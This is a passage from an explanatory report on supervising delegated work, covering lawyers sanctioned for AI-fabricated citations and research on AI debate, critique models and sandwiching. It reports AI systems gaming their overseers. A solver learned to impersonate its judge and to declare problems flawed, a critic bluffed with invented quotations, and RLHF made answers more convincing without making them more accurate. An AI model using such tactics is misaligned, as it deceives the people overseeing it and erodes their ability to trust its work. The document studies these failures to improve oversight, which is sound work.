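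Other reviewers disagree far more than this. In a study that Grossman and Cormack describe, two professional teams read the same 5,000 documents from a merger investigation. Of the documents that at least one team marked relevant, only 28% were marked relevant by both. Cormack and Grossman also cite an archivist who graded the same documents twice. Measured the same way, his two gradings overlapped by 60% to 81%, depending on the kind of record.

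A larger sample does not correct a grader's mistakes. Suppose the sample of 3,000 discards contained 24 relevant documents and the lawyer recognised only 12. She would still estimate recall at 70%, although the search had missed about 7,200 relevant documents and true recall was about 54%. If she read 30,000 discards and also recognised only half the relevant ones, she would count about 120 and again estimate recall at 70%. Her confidence interval would narrow to about 66% to 74%, and she would be more certain of the wrong estimate.

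Some of the extra effort would be better used to have a colleague grade a few hundred of the same documents without seeing the lawyer's decisions or any explanation from the software. The lawyer and the colleague could then discuss the documents they disagreed on. This only helps if at least one of them can judge the documents, because sampling reduces the number of judgements a supervisor has to make without making any of them easier.

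## What must a lawyer check when the subordinate is an AI system?

Lawyers who use AI also have to decide how much of its work to check. The American Bar Association addressed this in Formal Opinion 512 (2024), an advisory opinion that treats an AI system much like any other helper. Under the opinion, managers must set clear policies on how people at the firm may use AI, and supervisors must make reasonable efforts to ensure that those people follow the professional rules when they use it.

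A lawyer must have a reasonable understanding of a tool's "capabilities and limitations", according to guidance quoted in *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026). How much she must check depends on the tool and the task. She may check less if her earlier experience with the tool gives her a "reasonable basis for relying on its results".

In one of the opinion's examples, a lawyer has AI summarise a large set of contracts. She doesn't necessarily have to read them all if she has tested the tool on a smaller set and found its summaries accurate. The opinion doesn't specify how many contracts she should test. If she tests 50 and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be about 6% by the rule of three, or 60 faulty summaries in a set of 1,000. Her result may also stop applying when the vendor updates the tool, because a newer version can make more errors, as happened with ChatGPT's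 citations.

### Checking every citation

In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, the 2025 California appeal with 21 fabricated quotations, the court set a stricter rule for citations. It wrote that the lawyer responsible for a filing must have personally read and verified every citation in it, whether it came from AI or anywhere else. The lawyer in the case had used ChatGPT to improve his drafts and other AI tools to look for errors, but he did not read the result before filing it. The court fined him $10,000, had the opinion sent to his client and referred him to the State Bar, according to McGuireWoods' *California Appellate Court Issues $10K Sanctions in State’s First Published Opinion* (2025).

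Under this rule, the good record of a tool or a colleague makes no difference. A federal judge in California took a similar view of supervisors' duties in *Hill v. Workday* (2026). EDRM's *Supervisory Duties vis-à-vis “Hallucinated” Citations* (2026) reports that the judge wrote that a supervising lawyer should at minimum read and understand all pleadings and check their citations.

This goes further than the District of Columbia court's statement that supervisors need not duplicate their employees' work. The stricter rule is reasonable for citations, because looking one up takes minutes and reliably exposes an invented case. It would be a poor rule for 1,000 contract summaries, because checking every one would mean redoing the whole job.

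### Which rules are in force?

The table gives the status of the main American rules and proposals in early December 2026.

| Rule | What it asks for | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ABA Formal Opinion 512 | Checking that suits the tool and the task | Advisory |
| Florida Rule 2.515 | Signer vouches that authorities exist and are accurately cited | In force since 15 June 2026 |
| New York Part 161 | Careful review of AI-assisted filings, if the judge adopts the model rule | In force since 1 June 2026 |
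| California SB 574 | Personal verification of citations, and disclosure of AI use to the court | Signed 30 September 2026, probably in force from 1 January 2027 |
| California conduct rules | Verification of authorities, and AI policies at firms | Proposed, with comments closed on 6 August 2026 |

Under Florida's new clause on authorities, a signer who reasonably trusted a colleague's check has still made a false statement if a cited case doesn't exist. The clause lacks the qualification in the older part of the rule, reprinted in the Supreme Court of Florida's *In re* (2026), under which a signer vouches for good grounds only to the best of her "knowledge, information, and belief". Judges don't have to impose a penalty, though, and can presumably take the signer's care into account.

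The Florida court also barred local courts from imposing their own rules on disclosing AI use, which had become a "patchwork". In 2023, the federal appeals court for Louisiana, Mississippi and Texas proposed that lawyers certify that a human had checked any AI-generated text. It dropped the idea in 2024 and reminded lawyers that existing rules already required accuracy. In California, by contrast, lawyers must tell the court when they have used generative AI in a document they submit, under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 574* (2026).

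SB 574 combines the two standards of checking. Lawyers must take "reasonable steps" to verify AI output in general, but a filing may not contain any citation that a responsible lawyer has not "personally verified". An earlier version, quoted in Farella Braun + Martel's *SB 574 Advances*, was closer to *Noland* and required "the" responsible attorney to have "personally read and verified" each citation. The final text uses "an" instead of "the", so one of several responsible lawyers can apparently check the citations for all of them. It also omits "read", so it is unclear whether a lawyer may confirm only that a case exists. That should not be enough, because it would miss every real case that doesn't support the argument, an error that *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) examines.

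The citation rule has other limits. It is in a section of California law that excludes discovery motions, the kind of filing that contained the hallucinations in *Johnson v. Dunn*. A lawyer can also avoid a penalty under that section by withdrawing or correcting the filing within 21 days, even if the judge raised the problem. The 21-day window should encourage corrections, but it will also keep some errors out of sanctions orders.

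California's proposed conduct rules on AI became less demanding during drafting. The first version, reported in May in LawNext's *California Bar Proposes Rule Requiring Lawyers to Verify Every AI Output* (2026), would have required lawyers to check everything the AI produced. Under the June version, published in the State Bar of California's *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2026), lawyers would exercise professional judgement about what they put into AI and what comes out, but would have to verify only legal authorities. Managers would also have to make reasonable efforts to establish AI policies.

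In June 2025, England's High Court considered the five fake cases in *Ayinde* together with those in a second case, *Al-Haroun*. The solicitor in *Al-Haroun* had relied on legal research by his client, and 18 of the 45 authorities cited did not exist. The court said that more guidance would not be enough and that managing partners and heads of barristers' chambers had to take practical measures. It said judges in future cases would ask whether they had done so.

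### A supervisor who did not use AI

In *Cassata v Michael Macrina Architect, P.C.*, Kevins (2026) considered what such measures should include. A house on Long Island had collapsed during construction, and its owners sued the architect. Maria-Eleni Kiousenterlis, an associate at the law firm defending the architect, filed a brief that cited two nonexistent cases, attributed an invented quotation to one of them, and relied on two real cases that did not support her points. Opposing counsel noticed that she had copied much of the brief from one that another lawyer had filed in an unrelated lawsuit, where the judge had already criticised the fake cases.

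Kiousenterlis, who had been a licensed lawyer for about 14 months, denied using AI and said she had copied the brief from Westlaw without checking it. Kevins doubted her account but considered the conduct sanctionable either way. Her supervisor, Thomas Fleming, said he had seen no sign of a problem at his level of review. The firm had recently acquired the AI version of Westlaw, but Fleming told the judge that he did not "really know how to use any AI stuff".

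Kevins ruled that a lawyer who cannot use the firm's AI tool cannot properly supervise an associate's use of it. That is probably true of some tasks, but Fleming could have caught these errors without knowing anything about AI, just by looking up the citations. Opposing counsel also found it hard to imagine a brief "less tailored to this particular action", and a supervisor might have noticed this by comparing the brief with the owners' complaint.

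The firm's handbook restricted AI use but did not cover copying from someone else's brief, which might contain AI errors. Fleming admitted this might be a gap. A rule requiring someone to look up every citation would have covered both AI use and copying.

The supervisor may also have hired someone who uses AI. Kevins's chart of earlier cases includes *Mezu v. Mezu*, in which a Maryland lawyer left both the research and the checking to a law clerk who did not realise that the tools involved AI. Asking whether anyone had used AI would not have been a reliable check, because the clerk could honestly have said no. In *Dehghani v. Castro*, a New Mexico lawyer paid a company to supply a brief, which turned out to contain fake cases.

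### What are the penalties for?

Kevins fined Kiousenterlis and Fleming $1,000 each and ordered the firm to pay $8,000 towards the other side's legal costs. She considered whether the lawyers had verified the citations and been candid afterwards, and whether the firm had supervised properly. Fleming and another senior lawyer had helped revise a letter to the court that apologised for "citation inaccuracies" without admitting that cases were invented. Kevins counted this against them but referred no one for discipline.

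The following examples come from the same chart.

| Case | What the lawyer did once the error emerged | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| *Cojom v. Roblen* | Admitted it promptly and gave up AI | $500 fine |
| *Grymes v. Fodera* | Admitted it promptly and apologised | $2,000 fine and about $17,000 in fees |
| *OTG v. OTTOGI* | Admitted it promptly | $3,000 fine and an order to self-report to a disciplinary body |
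| *Gardner v. Combs* | Did not answer the court's first inquiry | $6,000 fine and orders to self-report in two states |
| *Deutsche Bank v. LeTennier* | Kept filing fake cases | $7,500 fine |
| *Ader v. Ader* | Filed more fake cases and misled the court | Other side's fees and referrals in two states |

Failing to check an AI system's work can be enough for a serious penalty, and concealment generally makes things worse. The lawyer in *Mezu* accepted responsibility, and the court still referred her case for discipline. Candour seems to help, but the lawyer in *Grymes* owed more in total than the less candid lawyer in *Gardner* because he had to pay for his opponent's time. In *LeTennier*, more than half of at least 23 fabricated cases came after the defence knew of the problem, according to the New York State Bar Association's *Avoiding Sanctions in the Gen AI Era*. The Colorado lawyer in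 *Crabill* had falsely blamed an intern and was suspended, though most of the suspension was stayed.

An invented case in a brief practically proves that nobody looked it up properly, because anyone who did would have found that it doesn't exist. The same inference doesn't hold for an overlooked precedent, which even a careful lawyer can miss.

The size of a penalty can also reflect whether it must be reported. A Los Angeles judge ordered a lawyer for the insurer State Farm to pay $999.99 for several motions with fake cases and quotations. A penalty one cent higher would have required notice to the State Bar, according to Law360's *State Farm Attorney Sanctioned $999.99 For AI Hallucinations*.

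### How often do legal AI tools make mistakes?

Under Opinion 512, lawyers should know how reliable their tools are, but the most cited figures are old. *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), by Varun Magesh and colleagues, tested AI research tools from the two main legal publishers. According to a New York court committee report that Kevins quotes, 17% of Lexis's answers were hallucinated and 65% were accurate, compared with 33% and 42% for Westlaw. The hallucinations included answers that their sources did not support, so these are not rates of invented cases. Kevins still relied on the figures in January 2026, although both products had changed since the tests.

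Newer results depend heavily on the task. The best models invented almost nothing in the Thai statute test, but *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026), a study of Indian law, reported a peak rate of 31.7% for confident but wrong answers. The models did well on established contract principles and older cases but had trouble with recent changes to statutes. A supervisor with limited time could therefore start by checking whether the relevant law has changed recently.

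Williams, who works for a New York appeals court, argues that lawyers need evidence of how often a tool makes mistakes, how serious those mistakes are, and how likely someone is to catch them. He finds that existing studies of legal AI measure only how often mistakes occur. The New York State Bar Association's committee on AI and emerging technologies acknowledged that independent benchmarks were not available and questioned whether supervision without understanding can work. It still told lawyers to vet their tools for reliability. The association approved its final *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers' Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) on 31 October.

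There seems to be no good experiment on how many AI errors practising lawyers catch. The Indian study surveyed 380 law students, and those who had come across fabricated citations said they checked more often. The experience may have made them more careful, or they may have found the fabrications because they already checked more. The survey relied on self-reports and did not test whether students could spot an error.

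Williams separates errors present in a document, such as a misquotation, from omissions, such as a missing precedent. He argues that reviewing the document can never reveal an omission and that only redoing the work can. This is somewhat too strong, since a reviewer who knows the field may notice that a leading case is missing, and a checklist can prompt her to ask whether anything was left out. But his claim becomes more accurate the less she knows about the subject.

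### Does checking cancel the time saved?

Joshua Yuvaraj, a law lecturer in Auckland, proposes in *The Verification-Value Paradox* (2025) that any gain in efficiency from AI brings a correspondingly greater need for lawyers to verify its output by hand, so the net value is often negligible. His reason, given in *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025), is that the more lawyers trust AI, the more damaging its mistakes become for clients. He calls the idea a hypothesis.

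Suppose a lawyer needs ten hours to research and write a brief with 30 citations. With AI, she has a draft in one hour, and checking the citations takes five more, at ten minutes each. That saves her four hours, unless she spends them searching for cases the draft may have missed.

*GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), an article on the Canadian legal site Slaw, replies that Yuvaraj offers no robust empirical evidence and that lawyers adopt AI for parts of a case rather than all of it. Law Journal Newsletters (2026) notes that verification takes little effort on low-stakes tasks and a lot on core legal work. These replies limit the paradox but don't refute it, because clients pay most for the core work.

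Yuvaraj's argument is weaker where a lawyer can check the work by sampling. He lists document review among the tasks where AI may add little value, but in the opioid study a language model saved more than 1,000 hours of human work. Reading a sample of 3,000 documents at one minute each would use only 50 of those hours.

He also seems to count some checking that lawyers must do anyway as extra work caused by AI. Under *Noland*, the responsible lawyer would have to spend the same five hours checking the 30 citations if a junior colleague had written the brief. Those hours limit how much time AI can save, but they don't increase as the tool improves, so they don't cancel every further gain.

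### A law firm built around AI

A firm can also reduce the checking by restricting what the AI system may do. In 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority, which regulates English solicitors, authorised Garfield.Law, a firm that uses AI to help businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims court. The regulator first sought assurance that the firm could check the quality of its work, keep clients' information confidential, avoid conflicts of interest and manage the risk of hallucinations. The system may not propose case law, and it needs the client's approval before it takes any step. Named solicitors remain accountable for everything it produces.

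The ban on case law prevents the error behind most of the sanctions described above. Much of what remains, such as the amount owed and the due date, can be checked against an invoice or a contract. The client's approval also helps confirm these facts, because a plumber knows whether a customer has paid him. He is much less likely to know whether the claim has a legal defect, so his approval can't replace a solicitor's check. The solicitors could sample routine letters to find common mistakes, but a sample would probably miss a rare one.

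## Can rival AI systems or AI reviewers help a weaker overseer?

Garfield.Law prevents one kind of error by forbidding its AI system to propose case law. An overseer who needs harder work from an AI system can't restrict it so tightly, but she can have a second system look for faults in the first one's work. The second system can argue against the first, like an opposing lawyer, or review the work and report to her. Either way, she may recognise an error she could never have found herself.

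### How debate works

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the first arrangement in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Suppose a manager wants to know whether a 300-page contract lets a supplier raise its prices, and she has no time to read it. A debate could go as follows:

1. One AI system answers yes and another answers no.
2. They take turns arguing, and each can read what the other has written.
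3. Each attacks the other's weakest claim, so the dispute narrows from the whole contract to one clause, and then to whether a definition on page 212 includes fuel costs.
4. The manager reads the definition and picks a winner.
5. The winner receives a reward at the loser's expense, and training adjusts both systems to win more often.

The main purpose of the proposal is to train the systems to be more honest. Training should do this if honest answers tend to win, and the systems may then answer honestly even without an opponent.

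Rival AI systems can help a weaker overseer only if the truth is easier to argue for than a lie. Irving and colleagues thought it would be, because a liar has to defend every claim the lie depends on, while the opponent only has to refute one. They tested a toy version in which the judge was a program that identified handwritten digits from six pixels of an image. The judge was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were chosen at random, and 88.9% of the time when two rival systems took turns choosing them.

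### Arguments too long to refute

A dishonest debater may be able to avoid refutation by making a very long argument. A tax lawyer can be sure that a shelter is unlawful and still be unable to say which of the 100 steps in its defence is wrong. If she challenges a step at random, she will probably pick a sound one and look foolish. The other side can make the argument without knowing where the flaw is. Researchers call this the obfuscated-arguments problem, and it undermines the claim that lies are easy to refute.

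Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras replied to it in *Avoiding obfuscation with prover-estimator debate* (2025). In their version, one system, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller ones. The other, the estimator, says how likely each is to be true, without having to find the false one. The prover can then challenge an estimate as too high or too low, and the debate moves to that smaller claim. In the tax example, the estimator could give each of the 100 steps a 99% chance of being right. If the steps are independent, the chance that all are right is only 0.99¹⁰⁰, about 37%, so the estimator can doubt the conclusion without identifying the faulty step.

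But the same arithmetic can make an honest argument look weak. If all 100 steps are correct but the estimator gives each one a 99% chance of being correct, the true conclusion also ends up at 37%. The mathematical guarantee therefore holds only if the truth has some supporting argument that still works when the estimates are slightly wrong. It is unclear how often hard questions meet this condition.

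In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained AI systems to play this game on questions about long texts, where the answers could be checked. Although they carefully matched the rewards to the theory, they describe the result as a failure of incentives. One experiment can't settle whether the method works, but this one shows that the guarantee may not hold for the systems people actually train.

### When the judge can't read the text

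Many early experiments gave the judge less information than the debaters. *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes a set-up in which two debaters have read a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words and the judge has not. The debaters can quote from the story, and the judge can see that the quotations are genuine. A judge who guesses is right half the time. Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an assigned answer that has a 50% chance of being wrong.

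Judges were more accurate with debate in these experiments. Michael and colleagues (2023) used people as debaters and judges, and the judges were right 84% of the time with debate and 74% with consultancy. Khan and colleagues (2024) used AI debaters. Human judges were right 88% of the time with debate and 60% without help, while weaker AI judges were right 76% of the time with debate and 48% without help. Making the debaters more persuasive also made the judges more accurate, as we would expect from Irving's argument.

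However, much of the benefit may have come from the quotations. A judge who hasn't read the story learns a lot from two systems that compete to show her the best passages, even if she can't follow a difficult argument any better than before. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) report in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that the advantage weakens when the judge can see the passage. The result is still useful for a supervisor with too many emails to read, but it is less relevant to one who has read a whole tax opinion and can't tell whether it is right.

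### When the judge can see everything

In 2024 Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested weaker AI judges on mathematics, coding and logic, as well as on questions about texts the judges could not see. Debate generally beat consultancy, but where no text was hidden, it did not consistently beat asking the judge for the answer directly.

Elasky and colleagues studied when debate helps such a judge. They used programming problems and ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles that require working out the rule that transforms one coloured grid into another. A stronger model proposed an answer, and a second copy of that model, the critic, could agree or disagree. A weaker model saw the whole task and the answer, and judged whether the answer was correct. In the comparison condition, there was no critic, and the proposer defended its answer.

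The table shows how much the critic improved the judge's macro-F1 score. This score gives equal weight to recognising correct answers and recognising wrong ones, so a judge can't do well by approving everything.

| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Change in judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Grid puzzles | +15.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Grid puzzles | +14.0 points |
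| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 points, or +7.3 with simpler instructions |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 points (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 points (not significant) |

These gains are the better evidence that a critic can help a judge reason about work in front of it, because there was no hidden text that could explain them. Some of the gaps in ability were also large. Gemini 3.1 Pro could solve 62.5% of the puzzles on its own, while Gemini 3 Flash could solve only 12.5%.

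In the two pairings where debate failed, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The judges also checked less when they had a critique. Elasky and colleagues reviewed samples of correct verdicts to see whether the judge had worked through the problem itself. gpt-oss-20B did so in 67–82% of the sampled verdicts without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one. Lunsford similarly read a motion less closely because Reeves had already reviewed it. The judges in the three successful pairings did their own checking at least 78% of the time, with or without a critic.

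Five pairings are too few to establish a rule. In a June update, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), the same researchers added mathematics problems and redescribed the condition as a minimum level of ability in the judge. The two descriptions may often fit the same cases, since checking a critique probably requires some ability. The difference matters because, if the judge must reach a minimum level, debate may not help the least capable overseers, who need it most.

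Even in the successful pairings, the judges scored within three points of the critic, so their verdicts were only about as good as the critic's. That is a good result if the critic is honest. It is also worrying, because nobody had trained these critics to win, and one that tried to mislead the judge might have had just as much influence.

### Do debates help people?

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested human judges recruited online with questions about ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). The researchers balanced the groups so that about half the judges began with a false general belief about the topic. Each judge chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and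 chose again. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words.

The share of judges who chose correctly rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% after a consultancy. The rise under debate was statistically significant, but this doesn't prove that debate was better than consultancy. Judging by the percentages, there were about 92 judges in the debate group and 80 in the consultancy group. With groups of that size, a nine-point difference in final accuracy could easily be due to chance.

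Even with debate, more than 40% of the judges were wrong, which is too high an error rate for an overseer who has to act on the answer. She could do better by acting only when she is confident. In a larger pool that included judges from another part of the experiment, those who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 were right 75% of the time. But they made up only 27.6% of the pool, so she would need another way to decide the rest.

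Combining several people's judgements also helped. When the researchers reanalysed the data by taking a vote within small groups after the debate, accuracy rose from 43.1% to 62.5%. Discussion did not improve accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2% among judges who talked the question over after reading the debate.

It is hard to say whether these judges reasoned better or just learned some facts. The debaters knew much more about the subjects than the judges did, even though they had no hidden document. A judge who believed that supersonic airliners had never existed could have learned otherwise from a debater who mentioned one, but also from an encyclopaedia.

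AI judges benefited less than people from the same debates. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, slightly worse than guessing. The models started out much more accurate than the people, so they had less to gain, and persuasive arguments for the wrong side could do more harm.

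### Critics that report to a person

A critique model is simpler than a debate. It lists possible flaws in a piece of work, and a person decides which are real. Saunders and colleagues (2022) trained one at OpenAI to criticise summaries, and people who saw its criticisms found about 50% more flaws. Larger models wrote better criticisms, but their own work was also harder to criticise. An overseer may therefore need a better critic just to keep up with a better producer.

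McAleese and colleagues (2024) did something similar with an AI critic for computer code. The critic found more bugs than paid human reviewers did, and on naturally occurring errors, people preferred its criticisms to human ones 63% of the time. But it also reported bugs that didn't exist. A person working with the critic found about as many real bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer false ones, so the human check was useful even though the person was the weaker reviewer.

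Experiments by Elasky and colleagues suggest that a single criticism provides most of the benefit of a debate. When they removed the later rounds, in which the proposer and critic answered each other, the judge reached the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases for the three successful pairings. On the programming problems, using two independent consultants did not produce the same improvement as adding a critic.

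False alarms were rare in those three pairings. Adding a critic lowered the share of wrong answers that the judge approved by 7.3 to 10 percentage points, while the share of correct answers that the judge rejected stayed about the same. When the critics erred, they usually missed a wrong answer. By contrast, fewer than half of the passages that GPT-5 flagged in the citation test by Liu and colleagues contained a real error. The tasks may partly explain the difference. If a critic says that a program fails on a particular input, the judge can try that input, whereas a citation missing from a database might still be real.

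### Learning to convince the judge

Apart from the systems that Guan and Hou trained, the debaters and critics in the 2026 experiments described so far were ordinary models following instructions. Training them to win could change their behaviour, because any system that learns from an overseer's approval can also learn from the overseer's mistakes. If the overseer approves a wrong answer because it is confident and well organised, training makes similar answers more likely, even if the system doesn't intend to deceive anyone.

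In *Language models learn to mislead humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard method of training a model on people's ratings. The training made the model's answers more convincing to human evaluators with limited time, but no more accurate. The share of wrong answers the evaluators approved rose by 24.1 percentage points on questions about a text and 18.3 points on programming problems. For a supervisor, this is worse than a subordinate who never improves, because her approval becomes less informative as training goes on.

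In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested whether an opponent can prevent this. They trained a model from the Gemini 2.5 Flash class to solve mathematics problems. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged the solutions without seeing the correct answers. When the solver trained alone, it soon learned to fool the judge, and its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. It wrote in an authoritative tone, declared problems flawed, and inserted comments made to look as if they came from the judge or an opponent. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such impersonation. The judge's reviews shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

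The researchers then also trained the same model to play a critic, rewarding it for persuading the judge to reject the solution. Peak accuracy rose only slightly, from 72.6% to 74.7%, while training with the correct answers reached 77.3%. The greater benefit was that accuracy stayed near its peak as training continued. This matters because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has started to fall, and so doesn't know when to stop training.

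The critic learned to manipulate the judge too. In early trials with no length limit, it wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time. The researchers had to limit it to 50–150 words, which could also prevent it from explaining a subtle error. Some critics were told to act as an "honest broker" and confirm correct solutions, but they became as adversarial as those told to attack. The reward mattered more than the instruction, much as weekly targets for new lawsuits mattered more than the deadline calendar at Kimmel & Silverman.

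The researchers also weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. The critic then bluffed and even invented quotations from the solution it was attacking. Letting the solver reply brought accuracy almost back to the level reached with the stronger judge. So later rounds may be worth having when the judge is weak and the critic has learned to win, although they made no difference to the verdicts that Elasky and colleagues studied.

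Another result bears on Irving's assumption that the truth is easier to defend. The researchers used the correct answers to train a critic to tell good solutions from bad ones, and it learned to do so reasonably well. When they instead rewarded it for convincing the judge of the truth, it improved only slowly. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge may have changed its verdicts too rarely, or judged too inconsistently, for the critic to learn from it. Whatever the cause, a critic that can identify the right answer can still fail to convince a weaker judge of it.

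This is the most encouraging evidence for debate as a training method, but it comes from mathematics, where every problem has one right answer. Kenton and colleagues note that when another team worked on easier mathematics problems, accuracy rose while the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections. Without an answer key, even detecting this would be much harder.

### AI reviewers that make the same mistakes

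In a statement of research priorities, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) observe that the leading developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI internally, including for safety tests, and that people may struggle to verify the resulting oversight. Two similar AI systems may also make the same mistake, as both sides' lawyers did with the fake cases in the California dispute over visits to a dog.

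*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) measured how far the errors of AI judges overlap, on a scale from 0 (independent errors) to 1 (the judges always err together). Groups of the same Qwen3 model scored between 0.94 and 0.97 on one test, and groups of the same MiniMax model scored between 0.66 and 0.71. Under a standard formula for correlated votes, *n* judges with correlation *ρ* are equivalent to about *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. Seven judges are therefore equivalent to only 1.04 independent judges at a correlation of 0.95, and 1.35 at 0.70. Errors were still correlated when the groups mixed models from different families.

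*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports 83 cases in which Jev, a cheaper, specialised grading model, had been confident and wrong. Three larger models, from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, graded the same cases, and the median of their answers matched Jev's wrong answer in 82 of them. The cases were chosen because Jev had failed, so the figure doesn't show how often the models share errors in general. Some of the reference answers may also have been mistaken, in which case the models were marked wrong for correct answers. Still, an overseer who asked the three larger models for a second opinion on these cases would have been much too confident in the result.

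Better models may not solve this. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable, and that AI judges gave higher scores to models resembling themselves. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, in which greater ability did not reduce models' preference for their own work and sometimes increased it. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Hong tested six recent models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group expects of its employees. If such a model also favours its own work, an overseer who asks it to choose between that work and an employee's could get the worse version.

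Diversity among AI judges seems to help somewhat. Carro and colleagues had panels of AI judges discuss a question after reading a debate. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, accuracy fell slightly, from 50.9% to 48.1%. In panels that mixed models from three companies and gave each judge a different persona, accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.3%. In the uniform panels, judges in the minority gave up correct answers more often than wrong ones, and in the mixed panels the reverse was true. Collecting each judge's verdict before any discussion is safer, since three-judge panels that had to reach a consensus did worse than those that only voted.

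### What a courtroom has that these experiments lack

Opposing counsel benefits from exposing an error, brings her own evidence and research, and argues before a judge who can look up the law. The table shows how closely the main experiments reproduced those conditions.

| Experiment | Did the opponent have a stake? | Did it have its own sources? | What could the judge check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues, 2024 | Partly: told to win and selected for persuasiveness | No, both sides had the same story | Whether quotations were genuine |
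| Carro and colleagues, 2026 | Only an instruction to defend one side | No, both sides were the same model | Nothing beyond the debate and their own knowledge |
| Elasky and colleagues, 2026 | No, the critic could agree | No, it had only the task and the answer | The answer against the full task |
| Kenton and colleagues, 2026 | Yes, a reward for getting the solution rejected | No, both sides were the same model | The solution, by working through it |

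None of the four gave the opponent its own sources, although these were often decisive in the legal cases. Morgan Lewis discovered the General Motors mistake while working for the bank on the other loan, and Luke Ryan recognised the worksheets when he inspected the evidence himself. An AI critic that reads only the finished answer can't find mistakes in either of these ways. In document review, a critic could search the original collection instead of the documents the first system had selected, using instructions and keywords from someone other than the person who wrote the first system's.

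The judges also had little access to outside records. Liu and colleagues' AI systems could search a legal database, but no opponent told them where to look. Nobody seems to have tested the combination, in which a critic with a stake in the outcome names a citation and the judge looks it up. This would be closer to how courts caught the fake cases, and it would suit a weak judge because she would only have to check a specific objection against a specific record.

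A lawyer who invents evidence also risks losing her licence, whereas the critic that invented quotations risked only losing the point. A simple program that compared each quotation with the solution, like the check used in the hidden-story debates, would have exposed the inventions without relying on the judge.

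## Can an overseer check the work in parts?

Comparing a quotation with its source checks only one part of an argument, but even a weak judge can rely on the result. An overseer can also check work in parts by grading single steps, asking specialists to rule out answers in their own fields, or questioning people about a sample of the work. To test such methods, researchers need tasks that the overseer can't do alone but that somebody else can grade.

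### Sandwiching

In 2021 the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed an experimental design called sandwiching, in which a model's ability lies between that of non-experts and that of experts. The non-experts must get reliable answers from the model without help from the experts, who grade the results at the end. In Cotra's example, people with no medical training try to get sound medical advice from a language model without consulting a doctor or a textbook.

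Bowman, Hyun and colleagues ran an early, simplified version in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022). Participants answered multiple-choice questions with and without an Anthropic chatbot. Some questions came from academic and professional exams, and others were about a story of roughly 5,000 words, which participants had only five minutes to consult. The researchers scored the answers against an existing answer key, so no experts took part.

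| Who answered | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Weighted vote of four people with the model | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

This result was encouraging in 2022 because people and the model did better together than either did alone. But the study had only ten participants, and the researchers excluded one from each group of five for doing too well without help. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, so they could learn which strategies worked. An overseer of a more capable system would not have that feedback.

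The participants were also overconfident. On 84 of the 100 exam questions, their combined vote reached the maximum confidence of 99%, but only 81% of those answers were right.

Several of their strategies involved breaking the question into parts. Some asked the chatbot about each possible answer separately, clearing the conversation in between. On the story questions, they asked for a quotation and looked for it in the text. They learned to trust the chatbot on facts more than on long chains of reasoning.

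The later debate experiments with hidden stories resemble sandwiching, since the judges knew less than the debaters and the researchers had the answers. Nobody can use the design directly on a system that is better than every expert, because nobody could grade the result. Researchers have to assume that if a method worked across a smaller gap between overseer and system, it will keep working across a larger one.

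### Grading each step

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, studied process supervision, in which people grade each step of a solution instead of only the final answer. In one of their problems, the denominator of a fraction is 7 less than 3 times the numerator, and the fraction equals 2/5. The solution finds the numerator as follows:

1. Call the numerator *x*, so the denominator is 3*x* − 7.
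2. Then *x* ÷ (3*x* − 7) = 2/5.
3. So 5*x* = 2(3*x* − 7), or 5*x* = 6*x* − 14.
4. So *x* = 14.

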